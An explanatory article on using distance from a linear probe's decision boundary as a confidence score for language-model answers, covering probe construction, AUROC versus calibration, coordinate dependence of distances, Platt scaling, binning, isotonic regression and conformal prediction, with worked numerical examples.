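# Distance from a Linear Decision Boundary as a Confidence Score for Language Model Answers

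## What is a linear probe, and what does it read from a language model?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to detect some property, such as whether a sentence is true or whether the model's answer to a question is correct. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and returns one of two labels depending on which side of a boundary the sum falls. Some researchers use an activation's distance from that boundary as a measure of confidence. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, fine-tune a model only on the questions whose activations lie farthest from the boundary. The meaning of this distance depends on what researchers trained the probe to predict and which part of the model the activations came from.

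### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the sequence through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to the state from the layer below. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

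*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state. The last token of each question has 29 hidden states, including the input to the first layer, for a total of nearly 60,000 numbers. A probe normally uses only one of these states.

### How researchers build a probe

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) followed the usual procedure. They had six models answer about 60,000 trivia questions at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. For each question, they stored the hidden state at the question's last token and labeled the model's answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. The result is a table with one row per question. Each row holds the hidden state, which is a few thousand numbers, followed by the label.

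Probing requires access to the model's activations. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and record its hidden states, but companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text. Published tests therefore mostly use open-weight models, the largest of which in *No Answer Needed* has 70 billion parameters. A laboratory can probe its own closed models, as Kadavath and colleagues did with Anthropic's in 2022. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that Kadavath's team released no code for others to repeat the test.

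The most common classifier is logistic regression. For a hidden state x, it computes the logit, w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit z into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until right answers tend to get high numbers and wrong answers low ones. Most training methods also penalise large weights, because a probe with 4,096 weights and only a few thousand training examples could otherwise fit chance patterns in those examples. The points where the logit is zero form the hyperplane, or decision boundary. Dividing the logit by the length of w gives the signed distance of x from this boundary.

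Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler method, taking w as the difference between the average hidden state for right answers and the average for wrong answers. About 160 questions were enough for robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540.

A probe's accuracy on its training questions is weak evidence that it works on new ones, so researchers hold some questions back for testing. If a dataset has several rows per question, splitting it by row could put the same question in both the training and test sets. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which pairs right and wrong answers to the same question, avoids this by keeping all the rows from one question on the same side of the split.

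The labels matter as much as the classifier. A birth year is easy to check, but a free-form answer needs a judge, which is now usually another language model. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, had a larger model grade each answer under three different sets of instructions and kept only the answers on which all three grades agreed. When people regraded 100 of these answers without seeing the labels, their grades matched the labels on 98.

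### Ranking and calibration

Most papers judge a probe by how well its scores rank cases. The usual measure is AUROC (AUC in some papers), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Doubling every score, or applying any other function that preserves their order, doesn't change the AUROC, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues can report it for raw scores that they never turn into probabilities.

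Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the disagreement. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

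A score can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Here are ten invented answers:

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes |
| 2 | 0.96 | yes |
| 3 | 0.94 | yes |
| 4 | 0.92 | yes |
| 5 | 0.89 | no |
| 6 | 0.88 | no |
| 7 | 0.86 | no |
| 8 | 0.84 | no |
| 9 | 0.82 | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | no |

Suppose a probe scores ten answers. The four correct answers score above 0.9, with an average of 0.95, and the six wrong ones score below 0.9, with an average of 0.85. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. With bins of width 0.1, the gap between average score and accuracy is 0.05 for the correct answers and 0.85 for the wrong ones. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53, which is very poor. This probe works very well for someone who acts only on scores above 0.9, but it would mislead someone who takes 0.85 to mean an 85% chance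 of being right, because all six answers scoring below 0.9 are wrong.

A probe can also be well calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones. If it gives all ten answers a score of 0.4, its ECE is zero because 40% of them are correct, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it ranks no answer above another. The ECE also depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Putting the table's ten answers into a single bin lowers it from 0.53 to 0.49.

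A high AUROC does not by itself show that the hidden state holds anything beyond what is obvious from the text. Showing that requires a baseline, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) has a good one in prompt length. Prompt length alone predicted, with an AUROC of 0.657, whether the model's code would pass its tests, while a probe on the last token of the programming task reached 0.881.

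*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a less favorable result for probes, in a task where language models had to write out conclusions. With crude labels that identified conclusions by keywords, hidden-state probes scored 0.856 on transfer to other data, while ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, scored 0.870. With better labels from two strong language models, the probes fell further behind. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the visible features scored 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. The visible features did well because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are easy to detect without a probe.

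### Three things a probe may predict

Researchers train "correctness" and "truth" probes on three different targets, and the names don't always show which one is meant. Suppose a model is asked which country the town of Hungerford is in and answers "Ireland", when the correct answer is England. A probe of the forthcoming answer reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer, and its label is "incorrect". A probe of the given answer reads the hidden state after "Ireland", and its label is also "incorrect". For a truth probe, the researcher supplies a statement instead of using the model's answer. If the statement is "Hungerford is in England", the label is "true", even though this model gets the question wrong.

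Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model's forthcoming answer would be correct, and found AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on held-out trivia questions. Because the model has not yet answered, the probe's signal must depend on the question and the model together, and much of that signal probably reflects the question's difficulty. The researchers also trained classifiers on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model, without access to the hidden states of the model under test. These classifiers outperformed the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but did worse on most of the other question sets.

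Once the model has answered, the answer itself provides evidence of whether it is correct. Liu and colleagues blanked out parts of the text in turn and retrained their detector each time. Removing the answer tokens lowered AUROC by about 0.01 when the model worked from memory and 0.02 when it had documents to consult; removing the question or the documents lowered it by at most 0.006. These drops are all small, and the detector is a neural network that combines several internal signals, so the result is only a rough guide to which tokens a linear probe should read. Such a probe can also pick up the model's own judgement of its answer instead of the answer's correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked models in a separate turn whether their own answers were right. When a confident verdict was wrong, directions fitted to correctness labels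 often matched the verdict rather than the facts.

Truth probes have the longest published record on open models. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on the hidden states of true and false sentences about six topics, including cities and animals. It classified 71% to 83% of sentences correctly, depending on the language model. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, showed that simple true and false statements separate along a direction in the hidden states of the larger Llama 2 models, so a linear probe is enough to tell them apart.

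Some studies fall between these targets. Cho and colleagues give the model a question with a right or wrong answer from their dataset, then probe the model's activations. The model did not write these answers, and they leave freely written ones to future work. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs every question with one correct answer and one wrong answer, taking the wrong one from the model's own output where possible. An AUROC of 0.97 in a study of supplied answers and one of 0.83 in a study of forthcoming answers therefore measure different things.

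### Which token and which layer

Nearly all researchers read the model's hidden state at the last token of the relevant text. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) explain in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this is the only position that can draw on the whole text, because attention in these models runs only backwards. Moving the probe by even one token can change what it reads. Marks and Tegmark read the full stop after a statement because the states at the last word were sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, all the sentences ending in "China" lay together, whether they were true or false.

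An and colleagues try reading from two positions. The first is the last token of the question, which they call the token before generation (TBG). The second is the last token before the end-of-text marker (SLT, for "second last token"), which they read after feeding the question and the model's answer back in. Neither position is consistently better in their fine-tuning results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) instead reads hidden states 48 tokens into a model's reasoning and keeps only the cases where the model has not yet stated an answer. These hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers in that test were wrong, and a language model fine-tuned to read the same text did better than the probe.

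Researchers choose the layer mostly by trial. *LUMOS* trains a separate probe on each layer, then tests the one with the best AUROC on a separate development set. Cho and colleagues compared layers in a similar way across eleven models. In the three GPT-2 models, all under a billion parameters, probes performed best at the last layer. In the eight larger models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they performed best between 46% and 75% of the way up. The comparison cannot show whether this difference comes from size or from instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), because all the larger models had received instruction tuning and the GPT-2 models had not.

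The best layer to probe is not always near the middle, and it varies with the task. For trivia questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best layer was between 44% and 79% of the way through five of the models, but in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 it was layer 76 of 80. On simple arithmetic, layer 32 of Llama 3.3 gave an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.835 for layer 76.

Poulis and colleagues found a similar dependence for statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes could separate true from false claims about city locations almost perfectly from layer 4, while arithmetic statements became separable much later. But probes from layers 4 to 10 got negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, and this error disappeared only in the middle layers. Testing the layers on only one kind of sentence would not have revealed it.

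An and colleagues use the final layer for both of their token positions. One of their two models is Llama 3 8B, and *No Answer Needed* found that layer 14 worked best on trivia questions for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Performance in that paper levels off around the middle layers, so using the final layer may reduce performance only slightly, but the signal is probably strongest in an earlier layer.

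## What does distance from the boundary measure, and how does it become a probability?

A linear probe trained at a chosen token and layer reduces each hidden state x to one number, the logit w·x + b. The signed distance from the boundary is the logit divided by ‖w‖. Turning either number into a probability requires extra information from labeled answers.

### Deriving the distance

Take two points p and q on the hyperplane. Both satisfy the equation of the hyperplane, so w·p + b = 0 and w·q + b = 0, and subtracting one from the other gives w·(p − q) = 0. The vector w is therefore perpendicular to every direction within the hyperplane, and the shortest route from x to the hyperplane runs along w. Let p be the point where this route meets the hyperplane, and let d be the length of the route, with a plus sign if x lies on the side that w points to and a minus sign otherwise. Then

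x = p + d · w/||w||

where ||w|| is the length of w, and w/||w|| is an arrow of length 1 in the same direction. Taking the dot product of both sides with w and adding b gives

w·x + b = (w·p + b) + d · (w·w)/||w||.

The bracket is zero because p lies on the hyperplane, and w·w is ||w||², so the right-hand side is d · ||w||. The logit is the length of w times the signed distance d, so d = (w·x + b)/||w||.

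For example, let w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that ||w|| = 5. The point x = (3, 4) has a logit of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and a signed distance of 20/5 = 4. Moving 4 units from x in the direction opposite to w/||w|| = (0.6, 0.8) leads to the point (0.6, 0.8), which is on the boundary because its logit is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

The distance depends on x's position along only one direction. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, two states can differ greatly in the other 4,095 directions and still be equally far from the boundary.

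### Why a distance is not yet a probability

A logistic regression probe gives a hidden state at signed distance d from the hyperplane a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−||w||d)), which depends on the length of w as well as on d. Multiplying w and b by four doesn't change the hyperplane or any hidden state's distance from it. But at a signed distance of 2, a probe with ||w|| = 0.5 has a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73, while a probe with ||w|| = 2 has a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98. We can't determine from the geometry alone which probability is right.

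In logistic regression, the length of w depends on the training data and the penalty on large weights. The more cleanly right and wrong answers separate, the longer w is and the more steeply the probability rises with distance from the boundary. When some hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, a longer w always fits them better, and only the penalty keeps it from growing without limit. This can easily happen with hidden states, because a probe may have as many weights as training examples. The probabilities then depend heavily on the penalty strength the researcher chose. In the difference-of-means probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use, the length of w is the distance between the two averages, and nothing in the method connects it to a probability.

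Dividing every logit by the length of w doesn't change a single probe's ranking of answers or its AUROC, because the length is one positive number for the whole probe. Ranking questions by unsigned distance from the hyperplane also gives the same order as ranking them by absolute logit or by how far the probability is from 0.5. An and colleagues, who keep the farthest quarter of questions for fine-tuning, would have kept the same questions if they had ranked them by how far the probe's probability was from 0.5.

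Dividing by ||w|| matters when comparing or combining probes. If a researcher averages the logits of two probes from different layers, the probe with the longer w tends to dominate. Averaging distances removes that effect, but hidden states generally grow longer from layer to layer, so a distance of 2 may be large in an early layer and small in a late one. It is safer to divide each probe's logit by the standard deviation of its logits over a fixed set of questions. Multiplying w and b by a positive constant changes the logit and the standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

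### How distance depends on the coordinates

The numbers in a hidden state are coordinates, and we can describe the same states with other coordinates. Suppose we replace every hidden state h with h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the matching probe, with new weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and a new constant b′ = b − w′·t. Then w′·h′ + b′ = w·h + b, so every logit and every verdict stays the same. Every distance is multiplied by the same factor, ||w||/||w′||, because the denominator is now ||w′||.

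In the example above, doubling the second coordinate of every point moves the point (3, 4) to (3, 8) and changes the weights from (3, 4) to (3, 2). The logit is still 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, but the new weights have length 3.61, so the distance rises from 4 to 5.55. The origin's signed distance changes from −1 to −1.39. Both distances grow by 39%.

The factor depends on w, so it can differ between probes. Consider the point (2, 1.5) and two probes whose boundaries pass through the origin, one with weights (1, 0) and the other with weights (0, 1). The point is 2 units from the first boundary and 1.5 from the second. Doubling the second coordinate leaves the distance to the first boundary at 2 but increases the distance to the second to 3. Whether a hidden state is farther from one probe's boundary than from another's can therefore depend entirely on the coordinates.

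Training a new probe in the new coordinates, instead of carrying the old one over, can give a different hyperplane. If the second coordinate doubles, a probe needs only half the weight on it for the same effect, and a penalty on squared weights is then a quarter as large for that coordinate. The new fit will tend to rely more on that coordinate, which can change the ranking of answers as well as their distances. Yao and colleagues note that a penalised fit carries over unchanged only when the change of coordinates preserves all distances, as a rotation does. An and colleagues train their probe with a penalty of this kind. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before training, which is common practice, may therefore change which questions a researcher selects.

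Rescaling a coordinate also changes the scores from a difference-of-means probe, even though the probe has no penalty term. If the average right answer differs from the average wrong one by (1, 1), the probe scores a point by adding its two coordinates. Doubling every point's second coordinate changes the difference to (1, 2), so the score becomes the first original coordinate plus four times the second.

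Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective doesn't fix a model's coordinates. A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state, λ, with an output vector γ for each token in its vocabulary, then turning these products into probabilities. If every γ becomes Aγ and every λ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it has the same value for both versions. Two models that behave identically can therefore place the same question at different distances from what is, in effect, the same boundary. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect calculations with ordinary Euclidean lengths and angles to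 be meaningful.

This argument covers the final hidden states, which An and colleagues use. Elsewhere in the model, the freedom to change coordinates depends on the model's design. Yao and colleagues show that the vectors attention compares inside a layer can be distorted in many ways without changing the hidden states between layers. They accept the objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about that model. But they argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from the geometry must first show that it is stable across training runs. The objection is a good one for someone who only wants to rank one model's answers with one probe, but it doesn't support the idea that a particular distance means the same thing in two models.

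Park and colleagues propose replacing Euclidean length with what they call a causal inner product. It makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. In the version they tested on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, one would divide the logit by the square root of wᵀC⁻¹w instead of by ||w||, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This again rescales all of a probe's distances by one factor. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among the inner products that meet their condition. Yao and colleagues also cite an objection by Golechha and colleagues that near-perpendicular directions arise anyway in high-dimensional spaces, so finding them is weak evidence for a particular geometry.

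### Signed and unsigned distance

Researchers use distance as a confidence score in two ways. Signed distance measures confidence in the language model's answer, so a higher value means the answer is more likely to be correct, according to the probe. Unsigned distance measures confidence in the probe's verdict, whether that verdict is "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows three invented questions and a well-calibrated probe with ||w|| = 1.

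| Question | Signed distance | Chance that the answer is correct | Probe's verdict | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0.95 | correct | 0.95 |
| B | +0.2 | 0.55 | correct | 0.55 |
| C | −3 | 0.05 | incorrect | 0.95 |

Question C has a large unsigned distance because the probe predicts with high confidence that the model will get it wrong. Someone who trusted the answers with the largest unsigned distances would trust the answer to C as much as the answer to A. Unsigned distance is useful for other tasks, such as deciding which of the probe's predictions are reliable enough to serve as training labels.

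The two scores also need different tests. An AUROC for signed distance should compare right answers with wrong ones, while an AUROC for unsigned distance should compare right verdicts with wrong ones. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

The ranking by unsigned distance also depends on the constant b. Changing b moves the hyperplane along w and adds the same amount to every signed distance, so the signed ranking stays the same, but the unsigned ranking can change. For example, if two hidden states are at +3 and −2.5, the first is farther from the boundary. If the boundary moves half a unit toward the first, they are at +2.5 and −3, and the second is farther. In logistic regression, b depends partly on the share of right answers in the training set. Training on an easier set of questions could therefore change which cases are far from the boundary, even if the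 direction of w stayed the same.

*Purging the Gray Zone* mixes signed and unsigned distance. An and colleagues define d(x) as |w·x + b|/||w||, which can't be negative. They then write that d(x) < 0 means the model believes it can't answer, and their algorithm uses the sign of d(x) to divide the selected questions into known and unknown. Taken literally, this would put every question in the known group, and the model would never see a training example with the answer "I don't know". But their fine-tuned models often abstain, so the code presumably selects questions by unsigned distance and then divides them by the sign of the logit.

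A third quantity, the correctness margin, is the unsigned distance with a plus sign if the verdict was right and a minus sign if it was wrong. If the model's answer to question C turned out to be correct, the verdict would be wrong and the margin would be −3. Computing the margin requires the true label, so it is unavailable for new questions, but it will be useful for conformal prediction below.

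### Platt scaling

The simplest way to turn distances into probabilities is to learn the missing slope from labeled answers. Platt (1999) introduced this method for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. They output a score rather than a probability, so Platt trained the classifier first and then fit a separate curve from its scores to probabilities.

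For a probe, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the probe on one set of answers.
2. Compute the signed distance f for each answer in a second labeled set, called the calibration set.
3. Find the two numbers A and B for which 1/(1 + e^(Af + B)) best predicts the labels in the calibration set.
4. Put each new answer's signed distance into the same formula.

Step 3 minimises the same loss as logistic regression, but its targets are slightly less extreme than 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which keeps the curve from becoming too steep on a small set. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the targets are 81/82, or 0.988, and 1/22, or 0.045. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that this problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. They also found that Platt's published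 code could fail numerically, and supplied a more stable version.

Suppose the fit gives A = −0.8 and B = 0.4. An answer at signed distance 2 has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.77. An answer exactly on the boundary has a probability of 0.40, and the even-odds point is half a unit to the positive side. Platt scaling can therefore correct a badly placed boundary as well as a wrong slope. The fitted probabilities are the same whether f is the distance or the logit, because A absorbs the factor ||w||. As long as A is negative, scaling also leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged.

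The calibration set must not overlap with the probe's training set. A probe usually separates its own training examples better than new ones, so a curve fitted to its scores on those examples would be too steep and the resulting probabilities too extreme. The instructions for Gist, a software package for support vector machines, require three separate sets: one to train the classifier, one to fit the curve and one to test it.

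Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that raw distances are not meaningful measures of confidence and that applying a sigmoid (the S-shaped function used above) doesn't calibrate them. They are right about a sigmoid with a fixed slope, which only maps distances to values between 0 and 1. Platt scaling is better because it learns the slope from observed errors. But it still assumes that accuracy is a sigmoid function of distance, and if the true curve has another shape, more data won't fix that.

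*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves more generally that no method that gives every distinct score its own distinct probability can guarantee calibration for all possible data, even with an unlimited calibration set. Roughly, this is because almost no two answers have exactly the same score, so we can't estimate the accuracy at one exact score from the data without assuming something about how accuracy varies between neighboring scores. Platt scaling makes such an assumption, which is also why it can work with relatively little data.

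### Binning and isotonic regression

Binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. After training the probe, a researcher computes the signed distance of each answer in a separate calibration set and divides the range of distances into bins. The share of correct answers in each bin becomes the probability of correctness for new answers that fall in that bin. If 160 of the 200 calibration answers between distances 1 and 1.5 are correct, a new answer at distance 1.2 gets a probability of 0.8.

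Equal-width bins can hold very few answers in the tails, where distance is supposed to indicate the most confidence. Gupta and colleagues recommend choosing the edges so that each bin holds about the same number of answers. They use a small part of the calibration set to place the edges and the rest to measure accuracy.

Unlike Platt scaling, this method comes with a guarantee that holds for any probe and any distribution of data. With B bins and N calibration answers in a given bin, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most

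√(2V · ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 · ln(3B/α)/N.

Here V is the variance of the labels in the bin, which is 0.16 if 80% of the answers are correct. The bound holds for all the bins at once with probability at least 1 − α. For ten bins, α = 0.1 and 1,000 answers in the bin, the bound is 0.06, so a measured accuracy of 80% means a true accuracy between 74% and 86%. With only 100 answers, the bound is 0.31, which is nearly useless. In a bin where 98% of 1,000 answers are correct, the bound is 0.03.

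The guarantee applies to the average accuracy of a bin. An answer with a probability of 0.8 belongs to a bin in which about 80% of answers are correct, but the bin may contain easy questions that the model nearly always gets right and hard ones that it usually gets wrong. Binning also gives all the answers in a bin the same score, so it loses any ranking among them.

Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy never falls as signed distance rises, and uses the data to set the bins. It first sorts the calibration answers by signed distance and gives each one its label, 1 or 0, as a provisional probability. Wherever a group has a higher average than the next group up, it merges the two and uses their combined average. It repeats this until the averages never decrease as distance rises.

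For example, suppose eight answers, ordered from lowest to highest distance, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The third label is higher than the fourth, so both become their average, 0.5. The sixth and seventh also average 0.5, which is lower than the fifth label, so all three become their average, 0.67. The final probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 1.

One weakness in the example is that the highest probability is 1 because of a single correct answer, and any later answer beyond that distance would also get a probability of 1. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) cites reports that isotonic regression often produces miscalibrated probabilities, and that it overfits more than Platt scaling when data are scarce. The paper studies the Venn–Abers method, which fits the curve twice for each new case, once with the case labeled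 0 and once labeled 1. The gap between the two probabilities shows how much the estimate depends on one label.

Gupta and colleagues prove their guarantee only for binning. Isotonic regression gives many answers the same probability, so their impossibility result doesn't apply to it, but this alone doesn't establish a guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a probability. For a correctness probe the possible sets are "correct" alone, "incorrect" alone, both labels, or neither. A user picks an error rate α, such as 0.1, and the method ensures that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, which works as follows for a probe:

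1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits a case badly. Here a natural choice is −d for the label "correct" and +d for the label "incorrect". For the true label, this is the correctness margin with its sign reversed.
2. Compute this score for the true label of each of n calibration answers that the probe has not seen in training.
3. Sort the n scores, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up. Call it q. With 500 answers and α = 0.1, the position is 450.9, so q is the 451st smallest score.
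4. For a new answer, include each label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.7, an answer at a signed distance above 0.7 gets the set "correct", one below −0.7 gets "incorrect", and one in between gets both labels. The calibration data determine the width of this uncertain band around the boundary. If the probe is wrong on fewer than 10% of the calibration answers, q can be negative, in which case answers close to the boundary get the empty set. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who apply conformal prediction to probes for true, false and neither-true-nor-false statements, interpret an empty set as a sign that a case is too unusual to classify. With the simple score used here, an empty set would only mean that the answer is close to the boundary.

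If the new answer comes from the same source as the 500 calibration answers, the score of its true label is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The chance that it is among the lowest 451 is therefore at least 451/501, or just over 90%. This argument does not depend on the quality of the probe or the shape of the accuracy curve.

A bad probe still produces useless sets. Gupta and colleagues point out that if every answer had a 50% chance of being correct regardless of its distance, the method would have to return both labels at least 80% of the time to reach 90% coverage.

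The 90% applies to all the sets together, so accuracy among the confident cases can be lower. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the errors occur among the other sets. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers get both labels and 400 get one. With 90% coverage, 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the true label, and all 100 are among those 400. The single-label sets are then wrong 25% of the time. Limiting errors among the answers that remain after abstention requires a method for selective classification, which Angelopoulos and Bates treat separately.

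The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so it could hold even if the sets contain the correct answer 99% of the time on easy questions and only 60% of the time on hard ones. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data, except by returning every possible label.

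Conformal prediction requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one pool of questions meet this condition. Draws without replacement from a shuffled pool also meet it, even though they are not independent, so *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes exchangeability as the weaker requirement. Many changes over time or between environments still violate it, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. For example, a threshold calibrated on last year's trivia questions carries no guarantee for this year's medical questions.

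Binning's guarantee also assumes that calibration and test answers come from the same distribution. Gupta and colleagues show how to repair this guarantee when the mix of questions changes but the chance of a correct answer for any given hidden state does not, by giving more weight to calibration answers that resemble the new questions. This requires knowing or estimating how much more common each kind of hidden state has become, and the error bound grows quickly if some kinds have become much more common and others much rarer.

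Selecting cases by distance can break exchangeability even when the questions come from one pool. If a user computes q from all the calibration answers and then looks only at new answers more than 2 units from the boundary, the 90% guarantee no longer applies to those answers. The user can restore it by fixing the cutoff in advance and computing q only from calibration answers that also pass the cutoff.

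## When does a larger distance mean fewer errors?

Platt scaling, binning and conformal prediction use labeled answers to estimate how accuracy varies with distance. None of them explains why accuracy should rise with distance, and isotonic regression assumes that it does. Whether accuracy rises depends mostly on how right and wrong answers are distributed along the probe's direction w, but also on the training method. A trend across all questions can reverse within a subset of them.

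### Two Gaussian classes with equal covariance

In the most favorable case, the hidden states of right answers and wrong answers form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with different centers but the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes a cloud's width in every direction. Let μ₁ be the average hidden state for right answers, μ₀ the average for wrong ones, and π the share of answers that are right. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. By Bayes' rule,

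log-odds(x) = log(π/(1 − π)) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀).

Multiplying out the first product gives the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and the second gives +½xᵀΣ⁻¹x. These cancel because both clouds have the same Σ, and the rest is linear in x:

log-odds(x) = w·x + b, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and b = log(π/(1 − π)) − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀).

This has the same form as the logit of a logistic regression probe, so a probe with exactly these weights would be calibrated without further adjustment. Its prediction at signed distance d would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(||w||·|d|)), which always falls as |d| grows. For example, suppose there is one dimension, the averages are 1 and −1, both standard deviations are 1, and half the answers are right. Then w is 2 and the boundary is at 0. The prediction is wrong 27% of the time at a distance of 0.5, 12% at a distance of 1 and 2% at a distance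 of 2.

A probe can rank answers well without these exact weights. Projected onto any direction v, the two classes are one-dimensional Gaussians with the same variance, vᵀΣv, so the log-odds are linear in v·x, with slope v·(μ₁ − μ₀)/(vᵀΣv). Accuracy therefore rises with signed distance for every probe that points even roughly from the wrong answers towards the right ones, although a poorer direction separates the classes less well. The difference-of-means probe, which ignores Σ, is one example.

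Whether a larger unsigned distance means fewer errors also depends on where the boundary is. In the Gaussian case, the error rate always falls as unsigned distance grows if the boundary lies between the two averages. Suppose we move the boundary in the example from 0 to 2, past the average for right answers. Counting both sides together, the verdict is wrong 50% of the time very close to the boundary, 79% at a distance of 1, 50% at a distance of 2 and 12% at a distance of 3. Most of the errors are right answers that the probe calls incorrect. Logistic regression would put the boundary there if only about 2% of the training answers were right, so this could happen if someone trained a probe on very hard questions and used it on easier ones.

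### Unequal spread and heavy tails

If the two clouds have different covariances, Σ₁ for right answers and Σ₀ for wrong ones, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the log-odds contain ½xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x. This term is quadratic in x, so no linear score can match the log-odds everywhere.

Suppose right answers still average 1 and wrong answers −1, but the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 3 for wrong ones. This could happen if right answers resembled each other while wrong ones were wrong in many different ways. The best single boundary is at about −0.5. At a distance of 1.5 on the positive side, 79% of answers are right. At 3.5 only 50% are, and at 4.5 only 12%, because wrong answers are more spread out. About 9% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones lie more than 3.5 units from the boundary on the positive side, so if someone trusted only those answers, 20% of them would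 be right.

Small differences in spread have little effect. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the log-odds rise until x is about 10.5, and practically no answers lie beyond that point. Differences in spread perpendicular to w have no effect in the Gaussian case, because the signed distance depends only on position along w. A researcher can therefore check this assumption by comparing the standard deviation of the signed distances for right answers with that for wrong answers, on answers left out of the probe's training data.

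Even with equal spread, a larger distance can mean more errors if the distributions have heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian. For example, with two Cauchy distributions of the same width, centered at 1 and −1, the share of right answers rises from 50% at the boundary to 85% at a distance of 1.4, then falls to 60% at a distance of 10. Far from both centers, the two curves are almost equally high, so a large distance is only weak evidence of which distribution an answer came from. Accuracy keeps rising with distance if the two distributions are shifted copies of one distribution whose log-density is concave (curved downward everywhere), as a Gaussian's is.

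### Evidence from class means

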